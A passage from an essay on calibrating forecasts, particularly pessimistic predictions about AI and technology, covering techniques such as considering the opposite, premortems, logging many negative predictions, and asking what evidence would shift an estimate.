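The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) divides remedies for biased judgement into those that change the thinker and those that change the thinker's environment. The best-known way to change the thinker is to "consider the opposite", or ask yourself why your first judgement might be wrong. Soll and Klayman's separate questions about the low and high ends work similarly.

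A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested adapting the premortem, in which people imagine that their project has failed and explain why. A pessimist would imagine that the supposedly distant technology exists 20 years from now and explain how it came about. Mayland did something similar before he forecast the Millennium Prize Problems. Another reader said the technique had never given them a new idea, and nobody in the discussion cited a trial of it on technology forecasts. The exercise takes a few minutes, and it might have helped Claude, because one obvious answer to "how did the proof come about within 40 days?" is that somebody had already nearly finished it.

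Muehlhauser advises pessimists to record many negative predictions, since people who write down only what they expect to happen never find out how often they wrongly rule things out. Predictions with short deadlines are the most useful. Suppose a sceptic lists 20 things that AI won't be able to do within two years and is 95% sure of each. They should expect to be wrong about one. If the forecasts are independent, a calibrated person has less than a 2% chance of getting four or more wrong. A single burst of progress could produce several misses at once, but the sceptic would then learn that their forecasts all depended on the same assumption. People who expect catastrophe can likewise list advances in alignment that they think nobody will make by 2028.

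Changing the environment can mean asking for probabilities instead of ranges, or making forecasters' records freely available. It can also mean asking forecasters what evidence would double or halve their estimate, since the estimate alone doesn't show how resilient it is. A forecaster who can't think of any evidence that would move them from 0.05% to 0.5% should probably spend longer on the question.

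None of these methods makes people fully calibrated. Even in the best of the range experiments, people's 80% ranges contained the truth only about two-thirds of the time. Another reader of Muehlhauser's essay looked at PredictionBook, a website where people record forecasts and check them later, and found that its users were well calibrated on the whole, except when they said 0% or 100%.
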